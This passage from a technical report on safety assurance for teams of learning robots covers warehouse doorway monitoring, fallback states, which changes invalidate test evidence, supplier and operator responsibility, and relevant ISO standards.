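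Monitoring must also detect situations that the tests did not cover. A detector on each robot can compare its observations with those from training, but it can miss an unfamiliar combination of situations that are familiar to each robot. For example, two robots may each have been at the door thousands of times but never arrived within a second of each other. The site therefore needs a shared record of arrival times, message delays and policy versions. As in the simulations, some of the measurements should come from equipment other than the robots' own sensors, such as a light barrier.

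The team has to decide in advance what happens at each threshold. These responses are examples:

| What the monitor detects | Response |
|---|---|
| More short delays than expected in a week | Engineers investigate while the robots continue working |
| Two policy versions that nobody has tested together | Only one of the robots may approach the door at a time |
| No robot gets through for five seconds while one is waiting | One robot, chosen in advance, backs out if the way is clear |
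| No robot gets through for ten seconds | An alarm calls the supervisor, and other robots stay away |
| The monitor loses contact with a robot | The others treat its last known area as occupied |

The last response is a fallback state, in which the system can safely remain when normal operation is no longer possible. Bragg and Habli treat the claim that the system moves into such a state as separate from the claim that the state is safe. The distinction is useful for a group because an emergency stop that halts every robot at once may leave one in a fire exit, just as the stopped robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A better fallback for the warehouse is "all robots are stationary and no exit is blocked". A robot already in a doorway would then have to leave it before stopping, unless a person is in the way.

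Some fallbacks also depend on people. If a network fault makes 20 robots request help at once, exceeding AERoS's limit of fewer than five requests, the supervisor may not know where to begin. The system should combine these requests into one alarm about the network and show which robots are blocking an exit.

The team should use records from service to revise the safety case. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using evidence from operation to update the list of threats and the tests that every new version must pass. After a blockage in service, for instance, the team would add the agents' starting positions to the simulation and reconsider the claim that no such blockage would occur.

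### Which changes invalidate the evidence

Bragg and Habli point out that a safety case remains valid only while its predictions hold. In a group of learning agents, a change to one machine can invalidate predictions about the others. Each piece of evidence should therefore carry a record of the policies, partners, floor plan and simulator version behind it. The team can then work out what a change affects:

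| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier retrains robot 1 | Solo tests of robot 1 and all joint runs with it | Solo tests of robot 2 and tests of the door alarm |
| The site admits another supplier's robot | Claims about the whole fleet | Joint runs of the original robots, for times when the new one is absent |
| The dispatcher uses a new timetable | Estimates of how often robots meet | Runs that begin with both robots already at the door |
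| The fleet grows | Tests of queues, radio traffic and the supervisor's workload | Solo tests |
| Engineers correct the simulator | Runs that depended on the error | Measurements on site |

The operator should judge whether an update matters by its effect on the group's behaviour, even if the supplier calls it minor. For example, an update meant only to save battery power may make the supplier's robots drive more slowly. They then reach the door at different times than they did in the joint tests, so those tests no longer represent the site.

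Retraining a policy can require considerable retesting. Five suppliers' policies form 15 pairings, including those between robots from the same supplier, and retraining one policy invalidates the test results for five of them. Until the new tests are complete, the site can keep the old version in service or let a robot with the new version work only when no other robots are nearby.

McDermid and colleagues warn that when a learned component is updated, behaviour that had already passed its tests must not become unsafe. In a team, this includes the behaviour of partners that were not updated. If the robots keep learning while they work, there is no fixed version to test, so the safety case would have to show that every possible update keeps their behaviour within safe limits, for example by relying on a shield.

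### Who answers for the whole

When two suppliers' robots deadlock, each supplier can show that its own robot passed its tests. McDermid and colleagues distinguish three ideas that help resolve such a dispute. Responsibility is a duty to ensure that people take or avoid certain actions to reduce risk. Accountability is the obligation to justify decisions, and authority is the power to make and enforce them. The person or organisation responsible for a risk, whom they call the duty holder, should have the authority to control it.

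McDermid and colleagues list "no single owner" among the causes of complexity in their framework. They also describe an accountability mismatch, in which nobody can be held to account for a failure of the whole system. This can happen when no organisation acts as the "system authority" and the developers rely on contractors to coordinate among themselves. McDermid and colleagues do not say who should take this role in a particular case, and they leave the details of how to allocate responsibility to later work.

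In a warehouse, the operator is the obvious candidate, because it chooses the suppliers, controls the building and can keep a robot out. The operator would own the global specification and the safety case for the whole fleet, while each supplier would answer for its own robots. To make this work, the contracts would have to require each supplier to:

- provide a sealed copy of its policy for joint tests, which need not reveal how the policy works
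- give notice before every update and allow the site to refuse it
- report positions and faults to the site's shared log
- accept stop commands from the site's supervisor.

Without the last item, the supervisor would be responsible for clearing the doorway, but only the supplier's control room could move the robot. McDermid and colleagues call this kind of problem an authority mismatch.

They also give two conditions for moral responsibility: control over an action and knowledge of its likely consequences. Neither supplier controls the other's policy, and neither can foresee a deadlock if it has never tested with the other's robots. Blaming either alone would therefore be unfair. The operator can get this knowledge from joint tests, and the right to stop robots gives it control. An operator that skipped the tests would still have to justify that decision.

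The problem extends beyond suppliers and operators. McDermid and colleagues divide control of a complex system into technical work, management and governance, and note that regulations often lag behind new technology. They cite a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian and the company had no case to answer under state law. In their view, the risk had passed to the pedestrian and the safety driver.

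### The position of standards

No published standard in this field gives a complete procedure for a jointly trained team. Abeywickrama and colleagues found that existing ISO standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots but not safety properties that arise at the swarm level.

For cars, the most specific document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in series-production vehicles. It gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, because AI applications vary too much for one set of detailed requirements. One clause covers measures during operation, including periodically re-evaluating the argument and retraining, reapproving and redeploying a component. An annex contains an STPA example, but hazard analysis is outside the document's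 scope and remains part of engineering the whole vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general, and its contents list has a section on requirements for supervised learning but none on reinforcement learning or groups of agents. It covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle that could affect safety, such as an external system that detects objects, but ISO says that developing those outside components is beyond its scope. Two cars from different makers could therefore each have a sound assurance argument even if no one has argued that they are safe together.

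The document is a publicly available specification, not a full International Standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. ISO plans to replace it with a series of International Standards. On 7 October 2026, it registered two parts as new projects: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Because these projects are new, neither part is ready for use. In June 2026, ISO also began work on a technical report about applying the existing specification to automotive use cases.

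Guidance that applies across industries suits a warehouse better. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A conventional safety function could suit the doorway, where a light barrier and a simple lock could admit one robot at a time whatever the policies had learned, provided that the lock never traps a person.

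TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.
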